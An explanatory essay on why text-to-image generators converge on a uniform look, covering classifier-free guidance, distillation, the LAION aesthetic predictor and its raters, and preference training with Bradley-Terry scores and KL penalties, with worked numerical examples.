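These habits change over time. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected senior-class portraits from American high school yearbooks published between 1905 and 2013 for *A Century of Portraits*. After removing students who weren't facing the camera, they had 37,921 portraits from 115 schools in 26 states. The portraits are a good record of convention because their format hardly changed over the century.

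The researchers measured smiles with the same lip-curvature angle that Weinmann and colleagues used on generated faces. They checked it against labelled smile intensities for six people in another dataset, and the angle rose with intensity. In the yearbooks, smiles grew rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s and then grew again.

American teenagers were presumably about as happy in 1910 as in 1950. To explain why they smiled less in photographs, Ginosar and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kotchemidova, who studied smiles in old photographs by hand. In the late nineteenth century, people posing for photographs still followed the customs of painted portraits, which avoided smiles because a sitter couldn't hold one for long enough. Etiquette also favoured a small mouth, so photographers told people to "say prunes". Kotchemidova suggests that Kodak then taught the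 public to smile for snapshots, through decades of advertising meant to associate photography with holidays and other happy occasions.

The yearbooks show that smiles increased, but not whether Kodak was the cause. Some of the increase could come from changes in who was photographed. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost half by the end of the 1960s, and the schools left out most African Americans until the middle of the century.

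Even so, a model trained only on the earliest yearbooks would produce mostly stern faces, and one trained only on the latest would produce mostly smiling ones. Both would accurately reflect their data. We couldn't conclude from the stern faces that people in 1905 wanted to look at stern portraits, and the smiles of 2005 are no better evidence of what people want to see. People can also enjoy a convention, but we can't tell from the share of smiles whether they enjoy this one.

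Ginosar and colleagues also averaged the faces from each decade pixel by pixel. The resulting mean images show the smile widening over time, but individual features blur together. For each decade, they also chose the student whose smile was closest to the average, which gives a sharp photograph of a real person. An unguided generated portrait is also sharp, but it is more like a photograph drawn at random from the collection, with any kind of smile or none.

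### Guidance amplifies what is distinctive

Few people see unguided pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that samples from a plain text-to-image model tend to be incoherent and to stray from the prompt, for reasons that are unclear. Almost all modern generators of this kind therefore use guidance. At each step, the sampler runs the model once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

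guided prediction = blank + γ × (prompted − blank)

The number γ is the strength of the guidance. When γ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with γ set to 7.

In an idealised version, guidance multiplies the probability of each kind of picture by a factor that depends on how typical it is of the caption. If p(x|c) is the probability of picture x given caption c, and p(x) is its probability in the collection as a whole, the sharpened distribution is proportional to

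p(x|c) × (p(x|c) / p(x))^(γ−1)

Suppose that people smile in 50% of all pictures of people, but in 70% of those with a certain caption. At a guidance strength of 3, smiles get a weight of 0.7 × (0.7/0.5)² = 1.372, and straight faces get 0.3 × (0.3/0.5)² = 0.108. Smiles then make up 1.372/1.480, or about 93%, of the guided pictures. If smiles were equally common in pictures without the caption, guidance would leave their share at 70%, and if they were more common there, guidance would reduce it.

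| Smiles among all pictures of people | Smiles among pictures with this caption | Smiles after guidance of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 17% |

In the middle row, guidance changes nothing, although most of the pictures show smiles. In the last row, most pictures with the caption show smiles, but the share is lower than in pictures overall, and guidance reduces it to a small minority. Guidance amplifies what distinguishes pictures with the caption from other pictures, so it favours the most common kind only when that kind is more common with the caption than in pictures overall.

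This could explain why DALL·E 3's portraits always smiled and Midjourney's almost never did, even if the two companies trained on fairly similar photographs. If half of all pictures of people smile, and 60% of the portraits in one company's training data do but only 40% in the other's, guidance of strength 7 would turn these shares into about 94% and 6%. This explanation can't be confirmed without the companies' training data and settings.

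### What real samplers draw

Bradley and Nakkiran proved with counterexamples that the sharpened distribution only approximates what guided samplers produce. The guidance formula works on noisy pictures at every step, and sharpening two noisy distributions isn't the same as sharpening the clean ones and then adding noise. The errors build up over the steps.

One of their examples uses a single number in place of a picture. Without guidance, the values for a given caption have a variance of 1. At a guidance strength of 3, the sharpened distribution implied by the formula has a variance of 0.5. But DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step, gives 0.39, and DDIM, which adds none, gives 0.25. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution. In this case, then, guidance removes more variety than the formula implies, and how much more depends on the choice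 of sampler, which most users never see.

Later work raises doubts about the middle row of the table in particular. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses captions that cover several kinds of picture, some more common than others. Early in generation, when noise hides the differences between the kinds, guidance pulls every sample towards an exaggerated version of the kinds' weighted average. That average is closer to the common kind, so by the time the kinds separate, few samples can still become the rare kind. Strong guidance late in generation then makes pictures of the same kind more alike in their details.

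In this account, a kind of picture can gain just by being common. However, Jin and colleagues assume that the blank-prompt distribution doesn't lean towards either kind. Any kind that is more common under the caption is then also distinctive of it, as in the first row of the table, so the analysis can't separate the effect of being common from the effect of being distinctive. Guidance leaves a 70/70 split alone only if the blank-prompt prediction reflects that split accurately. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that this prediction is a coarse approximation in practice, since pictures made with a blank prompt are much worse than prompted ones. If they are right, real guidance may well boost some features that are merely common.

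In Pfrommer and colleagues' own model, guidance exaggerates the features that set each kind of picture apart from the overall centre. It also concentrates samples around one picture, the one that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. The exaggeration explains the outliers that trouble Steyerl better than averaging does. If the bodies in pictures captioned "fashion model" are thinner than in other pictures, guidance could make the generated bodies thinner than those in most of the captioned photographs. Pfrommer and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, in a simple setting, strong guidance moves samples to the edge of what a caption covers and away from its most typical examples. Neither result concerns body shape, so the fashion-model example remains to be tested.

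The zero-noise picture is the closest thing in the theory to a "mean image", because it comes from the exact centre of the starting noise. But it is one definite picture, whose subject faces either left or right. To test whether guidance moves other pictures toward it, the researchers chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B without guidance split almost evenly between two options, such as the direction the subject faced or the colour of a flower. They generated 512 pictures per prompt at each of several guidance strengths. True zero noise often gave faulty images, so they sometimes used a close substitute for the zero-noise picture. As guidance increased, more of the pictures matched the zero-noise picture or its substitute. The other option never disappeared, consistent with their proof that this concentration has a limit.

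### Better first pictures, less variety

Guidance also makes colours more intense. In Jin and colleagues' tests with ten model evaluations per picture, a measure of saturation rose from 0.28 at a guidance strength of 3 to 0.57 at a strength of 9. When they weakened the guidance at the start and end of the process, saturation at the highest setting fell to 0.30. Some of the bright colour in the AI look may therefore come from a sampling setting rather than from the colours people like or photograph.

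Their evidence on variety is more mixed. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance repeatedly produced bathrooms with large windows and cool tones, while weak early guidance produced more varied rooms. But their overall diversity score hardly changed between strengths of 3 and 9, from 1.07 to 1.08. Weaker guidance at the start and end raised the score, to 1.22 at the highest setting. The faults that very strong guidance introduces may also count as variety.

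In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated up to 256 pictures per prompt and checked how good the best one was after one attempt, two, four and so on. If a model keeps returning the same few pictures, extra attempts help less. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a test of complicated prompts, guidance of strength 7 gave the best results on the first attempt. With more attempts, a strength of 3.5 soon overtook it, and eventually so did no guidance. Strong guidance made the model more reliable on many prompts, but also left more prompts for which none of the 256 pictures was right. Moderate guidance didn't always have this drawback. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, a strength of 3.5 stayed ahead on the same test however many pictures the researchers generated.

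Distillation, which makes generators faster, can narrow their output further. A developer trains a "student" model to produce in a few steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. One popular method matches the student's distribution to the teacher's by minimizing reverse KL divergence. As Tang and colleagues explain, this measure penalizes the student for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but not for pictures that the student never makes. If people smile in 70% of the teacher's pictures, a student whose people always smile gets a penalty of only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. With the opposite direction of KL divergence, the penalty would be infinite. A perfect copy would still do best, with a penalty of zero, but a student that can't copy everything can drop the rarer kinds of picture with little penalty.

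Tang and colleagues compared a version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium distilled to run in four steps (the student) with the guided original (the teacher), using ten pictures for each of 100 prompts. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pictures for the same prompt. It was 0.269 for the teacher and 0.214 for the student, about a fifth lower. When they replaced only the student's first step with the teacher's, the score rose to 0.312, higher than the teacher's. So most of the loss arises at the start, where the noise is strongest and the best guess is closest to an overall average. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) points to the same stage. Distilled models settle much of a picture's structure in a single step, while the original models need about 30% of their steps to get as far.

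Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four tests. The student scored higher in all 20 comparisons when each model had a single attempt, but the teacher scored higher in 16 of them when both had more attempts. For three prompts that both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its student could draw perfectly, the teacher's pictures were 2.5 to 3.4 times further apart in a space where distance reflects difference in content. A model can be made faster without this loss. One student, which had learned to follow the teacher's path from noise to picture in fewer steps, still scored higher than its teacher on all four tests with more attempts. When the researchers distilled the same teacher in different ways, a path-based method kept the variety that distribution matching lost.

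However, the narrower models score better on the usual measures. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the less varied student scored 5.61 on an automatic measure of beauty, against 5.33 for its teacher, and also scored higher on two models of human preference. A developer who compares generators one picture at a time would therefore choose the student and miss the loss of variety.

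## Who decides which training images count as good?

Developers also use aesthetic predictors before training to choose which pictures a generator will learn from. These predictors automatically score a picture's beauty without seeing a prompt. The best-known one comes from LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, which published enough about it for outsiders to trace the scores to the people who supplied the ratings.

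### A weighted sum

The LAION predictor doesn't work on the picture itself. It starts from the output of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and does so in such a way that pictures end up close to texts that describe them. The beauty score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e₁ to eₙ are CLIP's numbers for the picture. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor can then score any picture with very little computation, including pictures that no one has rated.

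A weighted sum is a crude model of taste. If soft backgrounds went with high ratings in the training portraits, they will also raise the score of a street scene or a picture of a machine, unless CLIP's numbers already separate the cases. LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that some more complicated models matched the ratings slightly better. LAION kept the simple model because its rankings of pictures from LAION-5B looked best "in our subjective view".

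### The people behind the ratings

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three collections.

| Collection | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Who rated them | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | How good an entry was for a contest's theme |
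| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts | How much they liked the picture |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures, chosen to teach the predictor about text in images | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers | How much they liked the picture |

SAC came from a bot that let volunteers on the chat platform Discord generate and rate pictures. The 50 most active people supplied 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,000 each. According to the collection's documentation, the participants probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Together, SAC and LAION-Logos make up 40% of the predictor's training pictures. At most 312 people rated them, and most pictures had only one rater.

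AVA has a much broader base, with about 200 votes for a typical photograph, but the voters came from one English-language hobby site. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews between them. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. They were mostly middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities.

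The AVA voters were also comparing each photograph with others in the same contest, so a 7 in a contest about skyscapes isn't really comparable to a 7 from another contest. LAION pooled all the ratings as if everyone had been asked how much they liked the picture. The AVA paper reports that contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. The predictor may therefore have learned to mark down frightening subjects, however good the photograph, and a filter based on it would then make the training data a little more cheerful. The effect can't be very strong if Mehta and Buntain are right that Stable Diffusion's pictures lean towards fear.

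Averaging the votes also hides how much voters disagree. A photograph that every voter rates 5 or 6 can have the same mean, 5.5, as one that half the voters rate 2 and the other half rate 9. AVA's compilers found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, such as those that used a technique in an unusual way. AVA keeps the full spread of votes for each photograph, but the predictor's training used only the mean. So one possible meaning of "average", the mean rating, does enter the process here, though only among the people who happened to rate.

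### One man's choices

Taylor and colleagues call their method trace ethnography, which means reconstructing what people did from the records they left. They used LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, the AVA paper and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains how he made the predictor. The video was unlisted, and they found it only by searching LAION's Discord server.

Schuhmann says in the video that he built the predictor on his own. He used each of the three collections once, without giving any of them extra weight, because that worked best according to his "subjective taste". He says that he can no longer find some of the code, and asks for volunteers to improve on the work. By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor. A version of the predictor is still in circulation as NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data.

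Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor follows one man's taste, which seems too strong. Schuhmann chose by eye between models that fitted the ratings about equally well, but the ratings came from other people, and any of the candidate models would have learned from them.

### How a threshold makes a training set

Schuhmann ran the predictor on the 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B with English captions and published sets of those that scored above various thresholds.

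| Minimum score | Pictures kept | Share of the English-captioned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Most scores lie close together, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the pictures that passed at 5. The ratings don't determine where the threshold should be.

The first public versions of Stable Diffusion used the threshold of 5, but only later in training. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 431,000 steps on pictures that had passed no beauty filter, then another 740,000 steps for version 1.4 on pictures scoring above 5, most of which also had to be large and probably free of watermarks. So the model trained on plenty of plain and ugly pictures before the filter was applied, but nearly two thirds of its training used the quarter of the collection that the predictor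 scored highest. According to Buschek and Thorp, Midjourney also fine-tuned a model on the 600 million pictures.

It is hard to say how far this applies to current generators, because developers have become secretive about their data. Stability AI says only that it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a wide variety of data, including "filtered publicly available data".

### What scores highly

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three sets of images to find out what kinds of images it scores highly. They mostly compared images scoring at least 6.5 with the rest, because researchers often use 6.5 as the cutoff for high quality.

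For the web pictures, they searched the captions of the 1.2 billion that had scored at least 4.5. They measured whether each search term was more common among the top scorers than in the whole set:

PMI = log (share of top-scoring captions with the term / share of all captions with the term)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a term is as common among the top scorers as elsewhere, and negative when the filter tends to remove it. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms tested, while terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be removed. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be kept than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

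The top set contains 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender", two with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". These counts partly reflect how rare some of the words are in captions generally, which is why the PMI matters. The 15,706 captions are only about 2.5% of the top set. Pictures of women are probably much more common than that, since a caption may say "bride" or give a name, but the count is not evidence that most of the pictures show women.

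Some of the other terms are less informative. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, so they appeared at roughly half the expected rate or less. But the search for "white" also picks up white walls and white dresses, so we can't infer much about white people from its score.

The filter also changes where the pictures come from. Among pictures scoring at least 4.5, the most common sources are online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Above 6.5, sites such as DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, become much more prominent.

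### Paris streets and Greek vases

Taylor and colleagues then used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The two most successful artists were Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscape prints. No African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work reached 6.5.

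The researchers call this an "imperial gaze", meaning a standard that judges all art by white Western taste. But the museum's departments differ in medium as well as culture, and medium may explain much of the result. The median score was 4.71 for the department of African, ancient American and Oceanian art, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, where one of 37,709 images reached 6.5. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, 4.29. If the predictor simply favoured Western art, it would probably not rank Greek and Roman art last. It seems to give photographs of objects low scores, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Comparing paintings only with paintings would show how much of the cultural gap remains.

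The third set, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, consists mostly of Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes make up 39% of the set but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high, nor did any work by Dalí or Warhol, and only one of Picasso's 762 works did. Among the works of Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French street scenes, 208 of 214 and 168 of 170 did.

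Cortès and Blanchard also distort the figures for cityscapes. About 12% of cityscapes scored at least 6.5, compared with 5% of portraits and 4% of landscapes. If all their works count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the cityscape rate to about 4%. The predictor gives exceptionally high scores to something the two painters have in common, but not necessarily to pictures of cities.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism, but their data only partly support this. Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89 and realist ones 5.87, and the museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings. The predictor seems to give higher scores to conventional pictures of recognisable scenes, whether or not they look like photographs. The researchers also connect its higher scores for images with captions about women to the "male gaze",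 the tradition of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers. Yet only three of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher, which doesn't fit that interpretation well.

A bigger limit is that the audit used a threshold of 6.5, far stricter than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion. The results apply directly to models that developers fine-tuned on the top set. For the early versions of Stable Diffusion, they show the direction of the predictor's bias but not how much it affected the selection of the 600 million training pictures.

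### Does the predictor know what people like?

A narrow group of raters could still have ordinary taste. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked online workers to rate 20 photographs of buildings, using LAION's question about how much they liked each one. The question did no worse than other ways of asking, and the workers agreed with one another quite well. Their average ratings rose with the predictor's scores, but the scores accounted for only 24% of the variation in those ratings. The predictor scored every building between 4.4 and 6.1, while people were more willing to rate a building very high or very low.

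This is a small test on one kind of picture, so the 24% is a rough figure. It still suggests that the predictor captures some widely held taste but misses a lot of it, even for buildings, where people's tastes are fairly similar.

In a 2025 post that Breunig quotes in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, Krea's engineers call the predictor highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. These traits closely match the AI look. The raters' tastes could plausibly explain the bias, because dpchallenge.com supplied most of the training pictures and hobby photographers tend to admire softly blurred backgrounds. But the quoted passage contains no measurements, and Jin and colleagues found that guidance can also brighten colours. Training the same generator with and without the filter would directly test how much the filter contributes.

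### Dropping the worst or keeping the best

The same engineers wrote that such scores are "useful for filtering out bad images". A biased score does much less damage when a developer uses it only to remove the worst pictures. Suppose that half the pictures in a collection are soft and half are crisp, and that both groups are equally good. The predictor gives the soft ones 5.2 on average and the crisp ones 4.8, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

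| Minimum score | Share of all pictures kept | Soft pictures among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 66% |
| 6 | 3% | 87% |

The bias is the same in every row. It hardly matters at a threshold of 4, but it almost eliminates crisp pictures at a threshold of 6.

Krea 2's training data followed the approach in the top row. Lee and colleagues introduced beauty and quality scores only as they raised the resolution of the training pictures. They used the scores only to drop extremely poor pictures, never to show the model high-scoring ones more often. They object to relying on the scores more heavily because a filter may treat a blurry picture as a failure when the photographer wanted motion blur or softness. They also argue that a bad picture can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because a model that has learned what the fault looks like can be steered away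 from it.

Even so, the Krea team removed many images, including duplicates, AI-generated images, pictures that captioning models couldn't describe properly, and pictures too intricate to learn at low resolution. When an early model kept producing flat backgrounds and odd borders, they built filters to remove the training images that had caused these flaws.

### Some standard is unavoidable

Few people would want a generator trained on everything. LAION-5B includes 72 million images from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations. Buschek and Thorp recount that Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 images in the dataset as child sexual abuse material. A beauty score isn't the right tool for finding abuse, so developers also need other filters. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes a process that starts by removing "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images", which still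 requires someone to decide what counts as low quality.

People can't make these decisions picture by picture. Buschek and Thorp calculated that looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second, as a full-time job, would take 781 years. A developer who skipped the beauty filter still wouldn't get the unfiltered web, because LAION had already used CLIP to remove pictures that didn't match their captions well enough. A threshold just 0.01 higher would have removed another 937 million.

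That is a good argument for having a standard, but it doesn't show that any particular standard is collective. In LAION's case, a few hundred AI enthusiasts and the voters of one photography site rated about 430,000 pictures. The predictor then applied their taste to 2.37 billion, or more than 5,000 pictures for every one a person had rated. The public's only part in this was posting the pictures.

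Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, calls for ratings from more people, including those from the Global South, those from marginalized cultures and those who don't use image generators or even computers. Taylor and colleagues think developers shouldn't aim for a better universal score, because any single number will hide disagreements about taste. They would rather developers measure describable properties, such as how realistic a picture is or which visual tradition it belongs to, and say openly which of these they favour.

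## How does training on human choices turn many tastes into one score?

The LAION predictor was trained on scores that people gave to individual pictures. Preference training uses people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt.

### What the raters had to judge

Several collections of such choices are public. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) presents choices gathered from the users of a web app. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents ImageRewardDB, built with an annotation company, and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) presents HPD v2, built with 57 contractors. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extends HPD v2 with newer pictures and more raters.

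| Collection | Choices between two pictures | What the raters had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 968,965 | Click the picture they personally preferred |
| ImageRewardDB | 136,892 | Rank pictures by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 | Rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | Choose the picture they preferred, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities |

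In Pick-a-Pic, users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. The app showed two pictures, the user clicked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. Kirstain and colleagues found their 6,394 users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the pool probably leans towards people who already enjoyed image generators. These users usually preferred pictures made with guidance of strength 9 to pictures made with strength 3. Strong guidance reduces variety, but users can't see that in a single pair, so a preference model can learn to reward strong guidance even though nobody chose less variety. *FestDPO* (2026) still trained on an enlarged version of this data, with 851,293 pairs, all from generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL.

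Xu and colleagues gave their raters a long rulebook. In most cases, fidelity and harmlessness mattered more than the match to the prompt, and pictures that cause "psychological discomfort" counted as harmful. Raters who followed it would often rank a pleasant picture above an unsettling one, even if the user had asked for something unsettling. They could also skip tasks that involved gore or horror. Some of the cheerfulness a model learns from this collection could therefore come from the rulebook rather than anyone's taste. Xu and colleagues, at least, were also aiming for an average, since they list "deviating from the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" among the faults they wanted to correct.

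The instruction for HPD v2 mixes two questions, what everyone would like and what the rater likes. If one picture looked better but another matched the prompt better, raters were supposed to rank the better-looking one higher. Fifty of the 57 contractors who did the rating were about 35 or younger. Only one of them ranked each group of four pictures in the training set, and Wu and colleagues didn't record which one, so nobody can separate the contractors' tastes. Pick-a-Pic records a user number with each choice, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit separate preferences for 631 of its users.

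The wording of the question affects the answers. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by their own aesthetic preference. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Under both instructions, people tended to give higher ranks to the real faces they found more attractive, and this tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The evidence for that difference is modest (p = 0.028), but it suggests that developers partly decide what the score will reward when they write the question.

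### A test for raters and a filter for agreement

Ma and colleagues were stricter about their raters than the other teams. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures, with 80% agreement. To qualify, a rater then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. This keeps out people who click at random, who would pass less than 1% of the time, but also careful people with unusual taste. Someone who agrees with the artists on 60% of pairs would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 96% for someone who agrees on 90%.

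A chart in the paper shows that 88.95% of those who passed were between 18 and 40, although its limitations section says the researchers didn't collect ages.

Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with a confidence above 95%. This confidence is a calculated score, not the share of raters who agreed. In one example, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 98%.

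Guo and colleagues object that this design throws away disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up. Only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs went through it, though they write as if all of them did. The rest came from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and the picks of Midjourney users. The HPD v2 pairs had to pass a different filter, a model trained on hand-picked examples.

Such a filter can also exaggerate the majority in the pairs it keeps, which may be worse than losing disagreement. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a cheerful picture to a sombre one. Nine raters judge each pair independently, and a pair is kept if at least eight agree. Only about 7% of pairs are kept, and the cheerful picture wins 95% of those. A preference model trained on them would learn from a near-consensus that doesn't exist among the raters. Even without the filter, recording only the majority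 verdict for each pair would raise the cheerful picture's share from 60% to 73%. The filter distorts the results less when one picture has an obvious defect, such as an extra arm, because nearly all raters already agree.

Ma and colleagues also added real photographs to mark the top of the quality scale, using an aesthetic predictor to choose them. They found that Schuhmann's open predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a new one on 20,000 labelled pictures and used it to pick about 58,000 photographs from roughly five million.

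### From choices to scores

Most preference models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. If the scores are equal, each picture has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring picture a 73% chance, and a gap of 0.405 gives it 60%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the preference model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. HPSv3, Ma and colleagues' model, correctly predicts about 77% of the choices in their own test set and 73% in Pick-a-Pic's.

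The formula treats all the choices as if they came from one somewhat inconsistent person, so it can't distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within a person. In one group of ten, six people might always choose cheerful pictures and four always choose sombre ones, and all of them might care a great deal. In another group, all ten might be nearly indifferent and pick the cheerful picture 60% of the time. In both groups, 60% of the choices favour the cheerful picture, so the formula gives the same gap of 0.405. Making every picture cheerful would fail four people in the first group but hardly bother anyone in the second. Pooling choices in this way also amounts to a voting rule, though developers rarely describe it as one.

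### How the penalty decides the outcome

A developer could simply train the generator to get the highest possible score. That tends to ruin a model, because it finds odd pictures that score well for the wrong reasons. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence is zero when the new model produces every kind of picture as often as the original did, and it grows as the proportions move apart. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on language models, includes a short proof that the best possible new model has these probabilities:

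new probability of x = original probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model's pictures are half cheerful and half sombre, and 60% of choices again favour the cheerful one. The gap in scores is 0.405, so training multiplies the odds of a cheerful picture by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Cheerful pictures, starting from 50% | Cheerful pictures, starting from 20% |
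|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 51% | 21% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 94% |
| No penalty | – | 100% | 100% |

The votes are the same in every row. If the model starts out making cheerful and sombre pictures equally often, then with β = 1, 60% of its pictures are cheerful, which matches their share of the choices. With β = 0.1, it makes almost no sombre pictures, even though they won 40% of the choices. The raters didn't choose β, and most of them probably didn't know it existed.

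The jump happens because the possible gain is fixed while the penalty depends on β. Going from half cheerful to all cheerful raises the average score by 0.20. It also raises the KL divergence by 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69 when β is 1 but only 0.07 when β is 0.1.

Even at β = 1, the model's original proportions affect the result, as the last column shows. A model that starts with 20% cheerful pictures ends up at 27%, although 60% of people chose them. To match opinion, the developer needs both equal starting proportions and the right β.

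Values of β from different systems aren't comparable, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Developers also don't always use this exact penalty. Xu and colleagues, for instance, limit how much the generator changes by mixing ordinary pretraining examples into its training.

Some systems skip the training, generate several pictures and show the user the one with the highest score. This has much the same effect as training without a penalty. In the example, a system that picks the best of four would show a sombre picture only when all four were sombre, about 6% of the time. Xu and colleagues tested their preference model by picking the best of 64 pictures.

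### Training without a preference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate preference model. It uses the solution above in reverse. If we know how much more probable the new model makes a picture, we can work out the score that would have led to that change:

r(x) = β × ln(new probability of x / original probability of x) + constant

The constant is the same for every picture made from a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each choice in terms of the generator's own probabilities. The developer can then train the generator directly on the recorded choices. In the example with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.405 means the odds of cheerful pictures must grow by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58, which gives 98% again.

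The probability of a whole picture is hard to compute in a diffusion model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain that preference training for these models usually uses noise-removal errors instead. The new model learns to remove noise more accurately than the original from preferred pictures and less accurately from rejected ones.

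Both routes can exaggerate the majority's preference when the data are one-sided. If the cheerful picture wins every recorded comparison, the best-fitting gap between the scores is infinite, and no value of β preserves any sombre pictures. A developer can stop training before then, but the stopping point then also determines how much of the minority's taste the model keeps.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

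In theory, the penalty rules out a complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that with any β above zero, every option the original model could produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be tiny. With β = 0.02, the example leaves fewer than two sombre pictures in a billion.

Real models may also be unable to reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favours narrow models. Suppose that training can produce only two versions of a model. One is varied, with an average score of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.1 from the original. The other is narrow, with a score of 1.00 and a divergence of 3. Training favours the narrow version whenever β is below about 0.017, even though its score is only 0.05 higher and it has lost most of the variety.

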